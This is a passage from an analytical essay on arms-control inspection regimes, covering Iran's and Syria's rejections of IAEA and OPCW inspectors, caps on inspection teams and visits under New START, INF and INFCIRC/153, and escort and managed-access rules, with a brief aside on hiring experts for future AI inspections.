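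A host state also has few other ways to judge an inspector it doesn't know. Any records showing that she once worked for an intelligence service are in her own country, which won't hand them over, but her nationality is on the list of proposed inspectors. Refusing her because of her nationality doesn't accuse her of anything, so it may harm her less than refusing her on suspicion of spying.

But excluding inspectors by nationality can deprive an inspectorate of people it cannot replace. Nearly everyone who has worked on nuclear weapon design comes from a country that has the weapons. If a host excluded Americans, Britons and French, the IAEA might have few people left who could tell whether a drawing showed part of a warhead. That would most benefit a host that was hiding a weapons programme. Training others would only partly solve the problem, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids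 the nuclear powers from helping other countries make nuclear weapons, and they guard design information accordingly.

Such bans also treat international officials as agents of their governments, which they have promised not to be. If each of two rivals excludes the other's citizens, and then the citizens of the other's allies, the organisation ends up with separate staffs for separate blocs. Colleagues would have less reason to trust each other's findings.

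A foreign intelligence service can get around a nationality limit quite easily. Suppose an inspectorate has 100 people, ten of them citizens of a rival of the host. Three of the 100 spy for that rival, two of them its own citizens and one a foreigner it recruited. Banning the rival's citizens removes two spies and eight honest inspectors. The third spy stays, and the host may now watch him less closely. Next time, the rival would recruit foreigners from the start. The CWC's designation rules also don't stop a refused inspector from reading a colleague's report at headquarters in The Hague.

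These objections are much weaker against a narrow ban that the parties agree on in advance. The challenge inspection rule excludes only two nationalities out of the CWC's 193 member states and applies whichever state makes the accusation, and the OPCW can train its teams with that in mind. A host that decides for itself which countries are "hostile" has no such limit, so it can add a country after an unwelcome vote or a critical report, and keep adding countries until it has excluded the inspectors who know its programme best.

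## What happens when a state uses rejections to weaken inspection?

Iran has rejected groups of IAEA inspectors at least twice, in 2007 and 2023. The 2023 rejections involved fewer people but, by the agency's own account, did far more damage.

### Iran refuses 38 inspectors, 2007

In December 2006 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. Iran's parliament responded with a law requiring the government to revise its cooperation with the IAEA. On 22 January 2007 a senior lawmaker announced that the first step under that law was to bar 38 inspectors from the country. According to *Iran Bars 38 IAEA Inspectors* (McDonough, 2007), the foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, said the names came from a list the agency had submitted and that Iran had a right to reject them.

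Two days later the agency asked Iran to reconsider, as Dawn's *IAEA asks Iran to reverse decision* (2007) reported. An Iranian diplomat replied that Iran kept out inspectors who behaved unprofessionally. Iran Watch's *Iran Bans 38 IAEA Inspectors* (2007) carries his remarks under a headline that gives a different reason, that the 38 came from countries which had supported the sanctions. The diplomat also said the agency had proposed more than 200 inspectors for Iran, so the refusal covered less than a fifth of them.

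According to Oneindia's *Iran bars entry to 38 UN nuclear inspectors* (2007), the IAEA said Iran's ban on 38 inspectors would not hinder its monitoring of the plant where Iran was about to expand uranium enrichment. That makes the ban look more like a protest than an attempt to prevent monitoring, although Iran reportedly later expelled the leader of the agency's mission.

### Iran removes the enrichment experts, 2023

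At a meeting of the IAEA's Board in September 2023, the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. That week, on 16 September, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. It had removed another shortly before.

Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, including people with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". He acknowledged that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" this, but condemned it as disproportionate and unprecedented. (The second word is debatable, given what Iran did in 2007.)

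Neither side published names or a number. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2023) reported that, according to a diplomat in Vienna, the team had lost all its French and German members and already had no Americans or Britons. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the removed inspectors came from three European countries, one more than the diplomat named, and nobody has publicly explained the difference.

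Iran's foreign ministry called the move a response to the four Western powers' "misuse" of the Board for political purposes, Axios reported in *IAEA: Iran expels several inspectors in "unprecedented" move*. Eslami said the three countries had behaved harshly towards Iran, and accused the inspectors themselves of having "politically oriented agendas". Grossi objected most strongly to the link with nationality. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), he called it "extreme and unjustified", because it made the agency's technical work depend on what its member states said about Iran. If other hosts followed Iran's example, a government would have to consider, before every vote on a suspected violator, whether the inspectorate would lose its best people as a result.

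On 31 October Grossi wrote to Eslami that the removals risked impeding inspections, echoing the clause that lets the Director General take repeated refusals to the Board. Eslami replied two weeks later that the claim had no legal basis, but that he was "exploring possibilities" to address Grossi's request. When the Board met on 22 November, Grossi called the removals a "very serious blow". The Board took no action, according to *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* (Davenport, 2023).

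### Why a few specialists matter so much

Iran later argued, in a *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that it had approved a large number of inspectors and that the removal of a few "pales in importance compared to the overall picture". The number removed was indeed small, but according to Dawn (2024), Iran had barred most of the agency's inspectors who were experts in enrichment, the part of its programme that most worried other governments.

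An enrichment plant passes uranium gas through centrifuges, which Iran connects in groups called cascades. The piping between cascades affects how close to weapons grade the uranium can get. In January 2023, inspectors on an unannounced visit to the Fordow plant noticed that Iran had connected two cascades differently from how it had declared. Samples from the plant then showed particles enriched to 83.7%, close to the 90% usual for weapons. Iran offered an explanation for the particles that the agency did not find inconsistent with its own information. But an inspector had to recognise the change in the piping before anyone could ask about it, and one trained mainly to count fuel rods at a power station could easily have missed it.

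A headcount of accepted inspectors can hide a large loss of expertise. Suppose a state has accepted 120 inspectors, 12 of whom know enrichment plants well, and each of those 12 can make 20 visits a year, for a total of 240. If the state removes eight of them, the list shrinks by only about 7%, but the remaining four can cover just 80 visits. If the plants need 150 visits a year, the agency can still report making all of them, even though 70 will not include an enrichment expert.

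Experience of a particular site is also hard to replace. An inspector who has visited a plant for years may notice that a door is new or that a manager has changed his story, details that seldom get into reports. The inspectors who stay may also ask fewer awkward questions if they think doing so could get them removed too.

The loss is only partial, because a rejected expert can still work at headquarters, studying satellite images and advising colleagues before a visit. The evidence of harm comes mainly from the IAEA, which has an interest in defending its staff. Grossi described damage to the agency's ability to inspect but didn't identify a violation it had missed as a result, though the agency probably wouldn't know about a violation it had missed.

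### Syria refuses one visa, 2021

Syria held up the OPCW for more than two years by rejecting one person. It had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The declaration had gaps, so in 2014 the OPCW created a Declaration Assessment Team to investigate them. Syria told the team that many original documents did not exist or were unobtainable, so the team had to reconstruct the weapons programme from interviews, site visits and samples.

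The team made progress. According to the OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), the team had held 24 rounds of consultations by February 2021, and Syria had amended its declaration 17 times. Syria acknowledged another production facility, research on five more chemical agents, and several thousand more munitions.

On 30 April 2021 the OPCW proposed to begin the next round on 18 May. Syria first replied on 16 August, offering dates in October. In September it refused a visa to one member of the team, whom the UN later identified as the lead technical expert. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2021) notes that this expert had worked in Syria many times over the previous seven years. The OPCW answered that Syria had no right to choose the OPCW's experts, and said it would not send the team until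 every member had a visa.

Speaking for Syria, Atieh (2022) told the OPCW's Executive Council in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Milad Atieh* that the country welcomed the consultations and had asked the OPCW only to replace one member with anyone else it chose. He said the previous Director-General had replaced two members of an inspection team at Syria's request in 2017 with "none of this fuss."

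Atieh also insisted that the assessment team was not an inspection team, which weakened his argument. The convention lets a state refuse inspectors and their assistants without giving a reason, but Syria could not rely on that right if the team fell outside those rules. A 2013 Security Council resolution also required Syria to give immediate and unfettered access to the people the OPCW chose. Syria therefore had a weaker legal case than Iran, whose safeguards agreement plainly allowed the removals.

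In 2022 Syria refused even a limited meeting in Beirut unless the OPCW left the expert out, the UN's disarmament chief said (United Nations, *Syria's Declaration on Chemical Weapons Programme Remains Incomplete*, 2022). The two sides agreed to exchange letters instead, but more than a year later Syria had sent none of the documents that could have helped resolve the open questions.

The OPCW then compromised by sending a smaller team in January and April 2023. The team could not hold technical consultations, and the OPCW described the results as limited. But samples from the April visit showed signs of undeclared warfare agents at two sites, according to several delegates quoted in the United Nations' *'Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies' Persist in Syria's Dossier on Dual-Use Chemical Agents*. The OPCW apparently collected valuable evidence without its lead expert.

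The next full round began on 30 October 2023, more than 29 months after the date the OPCW first proposed. A UN official said all the required experts took part. This suggests that Syria had backed down, unless the OPCW had changed the team.

Visa refusals were not the only reason the OPCW made slow progress in Syria. By September 2023, it had closed only four of the 24 questions it had raised since 2014, and progress had been slow even while Syria was admitting the whole team. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, Syria's new authorities granted visas and full access, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). Yet 19 questions out of a total that had grown to 26 remained open in June 2025, and OPCW (2026) gave the same count in February 2026. Missing documents and the size of the old programme probably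 explain much of the delay. Syria had declared 26 sites, but information from member states suggested there could be more than 100 others, according to OPCW (2025).

### What the remedies achieved

Syria and Iran both faced complaints to governing bodies. The IAEA Board did not formally ask Iran to take the inspectors back until 5 June 2024, almost nine months after Iran had removed them. Even then, the Board only called on Iran to reverse the removals, while it repeated that Iran's explanation of the uranium traces was "essential and urgent", the formula that gives it the power to require action. Eslami refused the next day, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024).

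That November, Western governments were preparing a resolution to censure Iran. Grossi went to Tehran, where Iran agreed to consider four additional experienced inspectors and discussed halting the growth of its stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%. The Board adopted the resolution a week later. The agency proposed the four inspectors on 12 December, and Iran rejected them all on 16 December, citing what had happened before the Board's session. Iran also sharply increased its production of uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records these events but doesn't say whether Iran had ever meant to accept the four. Perhaps Iran made the offer because it was threatened with censure, then withdrew it because of the vote. Or it may have made the offer only to prevent the vote, since it had promised only to consider the names.

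In the same month, however, Iran let the agency inspect Fordow more often and more intensively. It apparently would accept more inspection as long as it controlled who did the inspecting.

In April 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, because it had used chemical weapons and failed to declare them all. This was one of their strongest penalties, so Syria had little left to lose there when it refused the visa five months later. The Security Council discussed the matter repeatedly, but Russia defended Syria.

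Publicity did little better. Grossi condemned Iran on the day it removed the inspectors, and three days later the four Western powers demanded that it reverse the decision immediately. In the *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023), which the German Federal Foreign Office published, they promised to respond after further reports from Grossi. Iran did not reinstate the inspectors. Publicity did at least warn other governments that the inspections had weakened, which they could not have learned from the number of visits.

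Replacing a rejected inspector works when inspectors are interchangeable. It seems to have settled Syria's complaint in 2017, and in 2007 the IAEA could continue with the inspectors Iran still accepted. But Syria then cited the 2017 replacements as a precedent for rejecting someone much harder to replace. Iran said in June 2025 that it was ready to accept new inspectors, six months after it had refused four with the experience the agency needed.

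The OPCW also refused to work with a team the host had selected, as Richard Butler had done in Iraq in 1997. Iraq took Butler's inspectors back within weeks, under pressure from a united Security Council. Syria could wait because the Council was divided. By refusing to travel, the OPCW upheld the principle that a host may not pick the team, but this also meant that the team did not visit Syria for more than a year.

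Reciprocity can deter a state only if that state wants to inspect the other side. France and Germany could have barred Iranian IAEA staff from their nuclear plants, but Iran would have lost nothing it valued. Under New START, the United States and Russia each valued inspecting the other, but retaliation could still end inspections altogether. In August 2022, Russia blocked inspections from resuming, complaining that Western restrictions on flights and visas kept its inspectors from reaching American bases.

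### Access to Iran since the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, mainly over the unexplained uranium. Israel attacked the next day, so we cannot tell whether the finding would have made Iran more cooperative about inspectors. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, according to IAEA (2025).

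In September the two sides agreed on a framework for resuming inspections. Iran's foreign minister warned that it would be void if the UN restored its old sanctions (CGTN, 2025), and the sanctions returned later that month. Inspectors did go back to some undamaged facilities that autumn. War broke out again on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. In October Grossi asked the Security Council for immediate access, calling it "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

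In November 2026, the bombed sites were still closed to the agency's inspectors. The agency had not verified Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% since the first strikes, although its guidelines call for monthly checks. Grossi has said that this uranium could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The Associated Press reported that the agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which its inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began.

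The four Western powers told the Board that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors away, according to Murphy. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible amounted to blaming the victim, as PressTV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also complained to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The offer gives Iran a better reason than it had in 2023 to worry about who inspects it, since anyone who had recently been inside the sites could try to claim the money.

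Iran's veto over individual inspectors matters little while it admits nobody to these sites, but it will matter again if inspections resume. The agency would have to work out how much uranium went through three wrecked enrichment plants and where it is now, and the experts Iran removed in 2023 are among those best able to do that.

### Would states accept inspectors they could not refuse?

Defenders of a free veto can argue that some states would refuse inspection altogether without one. Iran's behaviour in 2007 gives this some support. Hardliners wanted the government to respond to the sanctions by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it barred 38 inspectors instead. Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies said at the time that Iran was "carefully calibrating its response", according to Electricity Forum's *Iran bars 38 IAEA nuclear inspectors*. A government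 under pressure at home has less need to expel all inspectors if it can retaliate by rejecting a few. Inspections also continued for almost two years after the removals of 2023, until the bombing.

There is little comparable evidence from states without a veto. Iraq had no right to refuse UNSCOM's inspectors, but it had just lost a war and was not free to negotiate. No one can know whether Iran would really have left the treaty in 2007. The veto did not keep Iran cooperating after the strikes of 2025, though few arrangements would have.

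Even if the argument is right, it does not justify a veto as broad as Iran's. Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though it makes a state wait 30 days to remove an inspector it has accepted. A treaty could go further and keep an accepted specialist in place until the host approved a replacement with similar experience. Under such a rule, Iran could still have removed every French and German expert, but only as fast as it accepted replacements. If it had rejected every candidate, as it did in December 2024, the experts it disliked would have stayed.

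## How many inspectors may come, how often and for how long?

A state that must accept inspectors it would rather refuse can still limit how many come, how often and for how long. Ten people who leave after a day will meet fewer employees and notice fewer routines than thirty who stay for months. The host also has to house, transport and escort everyone who comes, so it is not always clear whether a cap is meant to protect secrets or to reduce this work.

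### Short visits under New START

New START allowed at most ten inspectors on a team, although each side could have 300 on its list. The team could split into subgroups of at least two, which gave each inspector a witness and suited the host by limiting the team to five places at once. Most visits had to end within 24 to 30 hours.

New START let each side make 18 inspection visits a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight were Type Two inspections, at places with non-deployed weapons. START I had allowed 28 short-notice visits, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) pointed out that American inspectors had around 70 sites to cover then, compared with 35 under New START. The annual allowance therefore rose from 0.4 visits per site to about 0.5.

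The group also argued that New START's inspectors would collect as much information as before, because each Type One inspection covered what had previously taken two. Even if that is right, the number of visits also matters, because a host that is hiding something finds it harder to prepare for two short visits on different dates than for one long one.

Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the negotiations, told the Senate in July 2010 that the visits would deter cheating, because each side knew the other could uncover discrepancies in its data (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*). By a rough calculation, if inspectors chose 18 of the 35 sites at random each year, without visiting any site twice in the same year, a site with a hidden violation would have a 51% chance of a visit within one year and a 76% chance within two, though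 inspectors could still miss the violation once they were there.

A yearly quota can also run out. The treaty's second year began in February 2012. By October, the United States had made nine of its ten Type One inspections and Russia seven, according to a US government tally, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. Russian commanders could therefore expect at most one more American inspection of that type across all their bases before February. After that inspection, the Americans could not make another until the new treaty year, so an inspecting side has good reason to save its last visit.

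START I also set a limit for each site, allowing 15 inspections a year to check updated data or suspect sites but no more than two at any one facility, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This stops the inspecting side from concentrating on one sensitive base, but if a base has had both visits by March, its staff know that no more of these inspections will come that year.

None of these quotas limits what inspectors learn over the life of a treaty. New START allowed each side 18 visits a year, or 162 in the nine years before the pandemic stopped inspections, and each side's teams could combine what they learned once they were home.

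### Monitors who stayed for years

The INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, allowed both short visits and permanent monitoring. Under the text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a team of at most ten could make an ordinary visit of up to 24 hours, or up to eight hours longer if the escorts agreed. Teams that watched missiles being destroyed could have 20 members. Each side could also keep up to 30 monitors at one of the other's missile plants.

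The Americans went to Votkinsk, where a Soviet plant that had assembled the banned SS-20 missile was assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Nineteen inspectors joined an advance party of five there in July 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, an official American history. Four people at a time watched the gate, day and night, and inspectors patrolled the 4.7 km perimeter. That week, 22 Soviet inspectors arrived to monitor the Hercules rocket plant at Magna, Utah. Their leader expected a new group to replace them after two or three months.

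The monitoring lasted much longer than any one inspector's stay. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on 1 June 2001, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Monitoring continued at the Votkinsk missile plant under START I, which expired in December 2009. Russia refused to restore this monitoring under New START, as the Union of Concerned Scientists noted, and agreed only to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant.

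The risk to secrets depended on what inspectors could search, as well as on how many came and how long they stayed. Under the treaty, a team of ten visiting a military base for a day could search the whole site, including any building or container large enough to hold a banned missile. The thirty monitors who lived beside a missile factory for years had their buildings and instruments outside the fence, and their job was to check what came out. They could weigh and measure vehicles, but they could search only those big enough and heavy enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage.

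The monitors' closest check was to have a missile's canister opened. They could do this only eight times a year, when the host had declared that a vehicle held a missile large enough to need checking, and the missile had to stay inside. For most shipments they relied on outside measurements and, at Votkinsk, on an X-ray scanner that later caused a dispute. The Americans decided when to use the eight openings, so until they had used them all, the Soviet Union could not count on any particular canister staying shut.

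Off-duty monitors could travel up to 50 km from the plant, but only for leisure and with their escorts' permission. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet monitors in Utah spoke to local clubs and went to sports events, but their American escorts took them there and did not allow visits to private homes. The federation gives no reason for the ban, but a home visit would have given a monitor a good chance to recruit someone who worked at the plant.

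The United States housed the 30 Soviet inspectors comfortably. It built them a $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and tennis court in a nearby town, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet side paid for it, as the treaty required, and built housing for the Americans at Votkinsk in return.

### The IAEA's limit on labour

At large nuclear sites, the IAEA limits the total labour of its inspectors instead of the number of people or visits. Paragraph 80 of INFCIRC/153, its model safeguards agreement, sets the most time they may spend on routine inspections each year. For a site with plutonium, or with uranium enriched to more than 5%, the maximum is

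30 × √E man-days, but never less than 1.5 man-years

The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* defines a man-day as a day on which one inspector has access to the site for up to eight hours, and a man-year as 300 man-days. E is the amount of nuclear material the site holds or the amount that passes through it in a year, whichever is greater, measured in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 2,500 kg of uranium enriched to 20% counts as 2,500 × 0.2², or 100.

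If E is 100, the formula gives 30 × 10 = 300 man-days. That is below the floor of 1.5 man-years (450 man-days), so the maximum is 450. If E is 400, the formula gives 30 × 20 = 600 man-days, and the maximum is 600. The floor applies whenever E is below 225. For example, Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% comes to about 159 effective kilograms. If all of it were at one site, the formula would give 378 man-days, so the floor would apply.

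The maximum cannot be set below 450 man-days of inspection, but the agency is not guaranteed that many. Under another paragraph, it must keep routine inspections to the minimum that works.

Because of the square root, larger sites get less inspection per kilogram. The maximum is 4.5 man-days per effective kilogram when E is 100 but only 1.5 when E is 400. Inspectors check samples, so their work need not grow in proportion to the material. But a bomb's worth of missing plutonium is easier to overlook at a larger site. The IAEA assumes that about 8 kg could be enough for a bomb, which is 8% of a 100 kg stock but only 2% of a 400 kg stock.

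The agency may make only one routine inspection a year at a site with up to five effective kilograms of nuclear material. Above that amount, each reactor or sealed store adds 50 man-days to the total inspection time allowed in the state.

A cap on labour protects secrets less tightly than New START's caps, because it doesn't limit how many people share the work. The agency could use 450 man-days by sending two inspectors on 225 days each or 45 inspectors on ten days each. The two inspectors would get to know the plant far better, but with the larger group, 43 more people would have been inside. A host might reasonably fear the two inspectors more if its secrets take time to work out, and the larger group more if the secrets can be picked up at a glance.

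INFCIRC/153's cap is also generous. It allows about as much inspection at one plutonium plant with an E of 400 as New START allowed for Russia's entire long-range nuclear force. New START's 18 visits by ten people for 24 to 30 hours come to 540 to 675 man-days in the IAEA's units. The generous cap fits the difference in who employs the inspectors, though nuclear accounting is also slower work than counting missiles.

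The limit covers only routine inspections. If the agency finds a state's explanations inadequate, it can also seek a special inspection after consulting the state.

### Chemical weapons inspections

The *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets no maximum team size for challenge inspections. The OPCW's Director-General decides how many inspectors to send and must keep the number to the minimum the task requires. The Director-General can therefore send more people to a large chemical complex than to a single warehouse, but the host cannot know in advance how many escorts it will need.

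The convention limits an inspection to 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it, but the host can keep the team waiting longer than that before letting it in. The host has up to 36 hours after the team lands to bring it to the edge of the site. If the two sides disagree about where the boundary runs, they can negotiate for another 72 hours. The host must let the team in within 108 hours of its arrival. A team that landed at noon on a Monday might have to wait until midnight on Friday to enter, and would then have to finish by noon the following Tuesday.

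During the wait, the team may watch the exits and take samples around the perimeter. A host would struggle to remove a production line unseen, but it could send out documents, because inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site. The host has less time at sites it has already declared under the convention. It must bring the team to the boundary within 24 hours, and at most of these sites the briefing and discussion before entry may take no more than three hours.

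In exceptional cases, the host may admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site. This limits how many people see a secret, but it also removes the second witness that New START provided by requiring at least two inspectors. If a lone inspector reports something suspicious and the host denies it, no other inspector can support either account.

Ordinary chemical plants have stricter caps, probably as much to limit the cost to industry as to protect secrets. An inspection of a plant that makes none of the chemicals listed in the convention may last only 24 hours unless the host agrees to more, and no such site may be inspected more than twice a year. These sites and those making the least restricted listed chemicals share a national cap of three inspections a year plus 5% of the number of such sites the country has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites can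 receive eight inspections a year. One with 1,000 can receive only 20, so inspectors would need at least 50 years to visit them all.

### What the caps cost

A small team has less room for specialists. At least two members of every INF team had to speak the host's language, and each team needed a leader and a deputy. One person could fill two roles, but an officer chosen because he spoke Russian was not necessarily the best person to examine a missile stage.

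Long stays also require support staff, who take up places under the cap. By September 1988, 23 employees of an American contractor were working at Votkinsk, including engineers, linguists, physician assistants and chefs. With a limit of 30, that left seven places for the military commander, his deputy and the treaty specialists. A cap that counts everyone equally makes the inspecting side choose between a chef and another engineer. The negotiators could have avoided this by capping inspectors and support staff separately, but the host would then have had to trust that the support staff were not also inspecting.

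Short visits work best when inspectors have something to count. On most INF visits, the host first told the team how many missiles and launchers were at the site and gave it a diagram of where they were. The inspectors then had a day to check those numbers by looking and measuring. Under New START, the host similarly stated how many warheads each missile carried so that inspectors could check.

A short visit is much less useful for finding out what a state has left off its declaration, as the OPCW's long effort in Syria suggests. A single 84-hour visit might have settled whether a particular building there contained nerve agent, but it could hardly have replaced years of interviewing people and comparing documents.

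Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which takes more expertise than checking whether a substance is present. They also expect people with that expertise to be hard to hire. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that could afford only a few such engineers would need to learn as much as possible from each visit. A 24-hour limit might give them time to count the chips in a data centre but not to work out what the chips had been used for.

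## What may escorts control, and what may they not block?

Escorts drive the inspectors, get doors unlocked and pass on questions, so they partly determine how much inspectors learn in the time they have. An unhelpful escort could easily use up a 24-hour visit. Arms control agreements let the host supervise inspectors in this way but restrict what escorts may delay.

### Movement and conversation under New START

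New START's escorts met an inspection team at the airport and stayed with it until it flew home. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, inspectors could travel around the host country only at the escorts' discretion. Officials from the inspectors' embassy also met them but could not accompany them to the base, according to *New START ABA*, the US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty.

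Inspectors could communicate with the host's personnel only through the escorts. The practical reason, according to the analysis, was that inspectors might otherwise make requests directly to the base's staff. The rule also made it harder for an inspector to question or befriend a missile technician. Some escorts had to work at the base, because someone from headquarters might not know which areas were dangerous or secret.

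The host also supplied the inspectors' telephones. It had to let them contact their embassy and give subgroups a way to talk to each other, but it controlled all the equipment. Inspectors had to assume the host was listening, so a team that found something odd could hardly discuss it by phone with experts at home. Unlike them, chemical weapons inspectors may use their own approved equipment to contact The Hague, and their own radios to stay in touch with colleagues patrolling the edge of a site.

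Under New START, escorts had 24 hours to get the inspection team to the base it had chosen, and one hour after arrival to complete the briefing. A day is long enough to move a missile, so within an hour of the team's choice, the host had to stop removing missiles and mobile launchers from the base, keep closed silo doors shut and start no work on warheads.

A host could also have undermined a visit by keeping most of a base's weapons elsewhere. If fewer than half of the base's deployed land-based missiles were present, the team could choose another site or go home without using up one of its yearly inspections. The threshold was 30% for submarine missiles and 70% for bombers.

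The host could close a base to inspectors completely, but only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, such as when an air base was supporting a military operation or a natural disaster had damaged the site. It had to explain the exemption through diplomatic channels. The two governments agreed that exemptions should be infrequent, but the analysis gives no maximum.

### Counting warheads under covers

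A host can hide an object from the inspectors checking it, as in New START's warhead counts. A missile's warheads sit inside reentry vehicles, cone-shaped shells that protect them as they fall back through the atmosphere. Their design is secret, partly because it affects how accurately the warheads fall. But the treaty counted each reentry vehicle on a deployed missile as one warhead, so inspectors needed to know only how many there were.

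Suppose the host has declared three reentry vehicles on a missile in a silo. It may show them at the silo, or take them to a closed building, in which case the count goes like this:

1. The escorts state in writing how many reentry vehicles each missile at the base carries, and the team leader then picks one missile.
2. At the silo, the team checks the location with a satellite receiver. Inspectors watch the silo's rim while the door opens, normally from within 50 metres. The escorts must show them that no vehicle entering or leaving the area is carrying reentry vehicles.
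3. The host removes the front section, the part of the missile that holds the reentry vehicles, and drives it to the building. Inspectors follow and keep the vehicle in sight.
4. Inspectors check that the building contains no other reentry vehicles. They also look at the covers that the host is going to use, and measure any rigid ones.
5. The inspectors wait outside and watch or seal the exits while the host fits the covers.
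6. Each inspector may look at the covered front section for up to 15 minutes. The escorts choose where the inspectors stand, but it must be within five metres and give a clear view.
7. The inspectors search the building again, in case the host has taken a reentry vehicle off and left it there.

If the missile really carried four reentry vehicles, the host would struggle to hide the fourth. Anything it removed in the building would still be there when inspectors searched a second time. It would need an unusually large cover to fit two under one, and inspectors would have seen that cover beforehand. It could claim that the fourth object was a decoy, but the escorts would then have to satisfy the inspectors that it was not nuclear, perhaps with a neutron detector. The main weakness was the small sample, since a team could choose only one missile per visit for a warhead count.

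In 2005 the US State Department complained that Russia's covers under START I, and the way Russia fitted them, had in some cases hampered American inspectors trying to confirm the number of reentry vehicles. START I and New START both let the host choose its covers as long as they did not prevent the count. New START let inspectors measure a rigid cover in advance but only look at a soft one, so the two sides could still have disagreed about how bulky a soft cover might be.

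The method works because inspectors don't need to know what is inside each reentry vehicle. If the treaty had limited only warheads above a certain explosive power, inspectors would have learned almost nothing from seeing three covered cones.

### Interviews with an official in the room

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, escorts accompany inspectors only if the inspected state asks for them, and they must not delay or otherwise hinder the team. Inspectors may not operate plant equipment themselves. If they want to see a pump running, for example, they ask the plant's representative, who must run it "to the extent possible".

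Interviews give the host state more control, because its representatives sit in and may object to questions they consider irrelevant to the inspection. If the head of the team insists that a question is relevant, the team puts it to the state in writing. The team may record in its report that the state refused an interview or would not let someone answer.

This protects a company whose chemist might otherwise be asked about an unpatented process. But the employee may never answer the disputed question, because the written reply comes from the state, which can draft it with lawyers. The rule sets no deadline, so at a plant where the inspection lasts only 24 hours, the team could leave before the reply arrives. The host also arranges interpreters where the team needs them, so inspectors may hear an employee's answer only through someone the host has chosen.

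An employee who knows of a violation is unlikely to mention it in front of an official, and a right to private interviews helps only if people believe that their government won't punish them for using it. In November 2002, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview Iraqis in private and even to take them abroad, but this made little difference at first. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors looking for chemical and biological weapons, told the Council in January 2003 that they had asked 11 people for interviews in Baghdad. All had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the offices of the government body that dealt with the inspectors.

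The IAEA's INFCIRC/153 has almost the same rule on escorts as the chemical treaty. Paragraph 89 lets the state's representatives accompany inspectors as long as they do not delay or otherwise impede them. The document has no comparable procedure for interviews, because routine nuclear inspections mainly involve checking records and measuring material. Escorts also have less to negotiate during a routine inspection, because the agency and the state agree in advance on "strategic points" in each plant, and inspectors normally go only to those.

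### Managed access, measure by measure

In a challenge inspection, chemical weapons inspectors may have to enter a place whose owner never expected them. The Chemical Weapons Convention's section on these inspections lists several forms of managed access that the host may use to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and it does not rule out others.

Some of these measures let the host hide information by removing sensitive papers from offices, covering displays, stores and equipment, logging off computers and switching off instruments that show data. Removing papers about a radar does not harm the inspection. But the host could remove production records in the same way, and inspectors cannot tell from an empty desk what was on it.

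The host may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's three lists and their breakdown products. This keeps a company's formula secret, but it could miss a weapon that is not on the lists. The treaty's members did not agree to add the Novichok nerve agents until 2019, the year after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England.

With random selection, the host opens only a set number or percentage of the buildings, or of the rooms inside a sensitive building, and the inspectors choose which. Suppose a building has 40 rooms and the host agrees to open ten. If one room contains evidence of a violation, the inspectors have a 25% chance of choosing it. If four rooms do, they have about a 70% chance of choosing at least one. So the method works fairly well for detecting a large programme but poorly for detecting a single hidden store. The host still has to do almost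 as much preparation as if it were opening all 40 rooms, because the inspectors might choose any of them.

In exceptional cases, the host may also admit only individual inspectors, at the cost of the second witness that a pair would provide.

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, let inspectors look into a room from the doorway, or propose another method.

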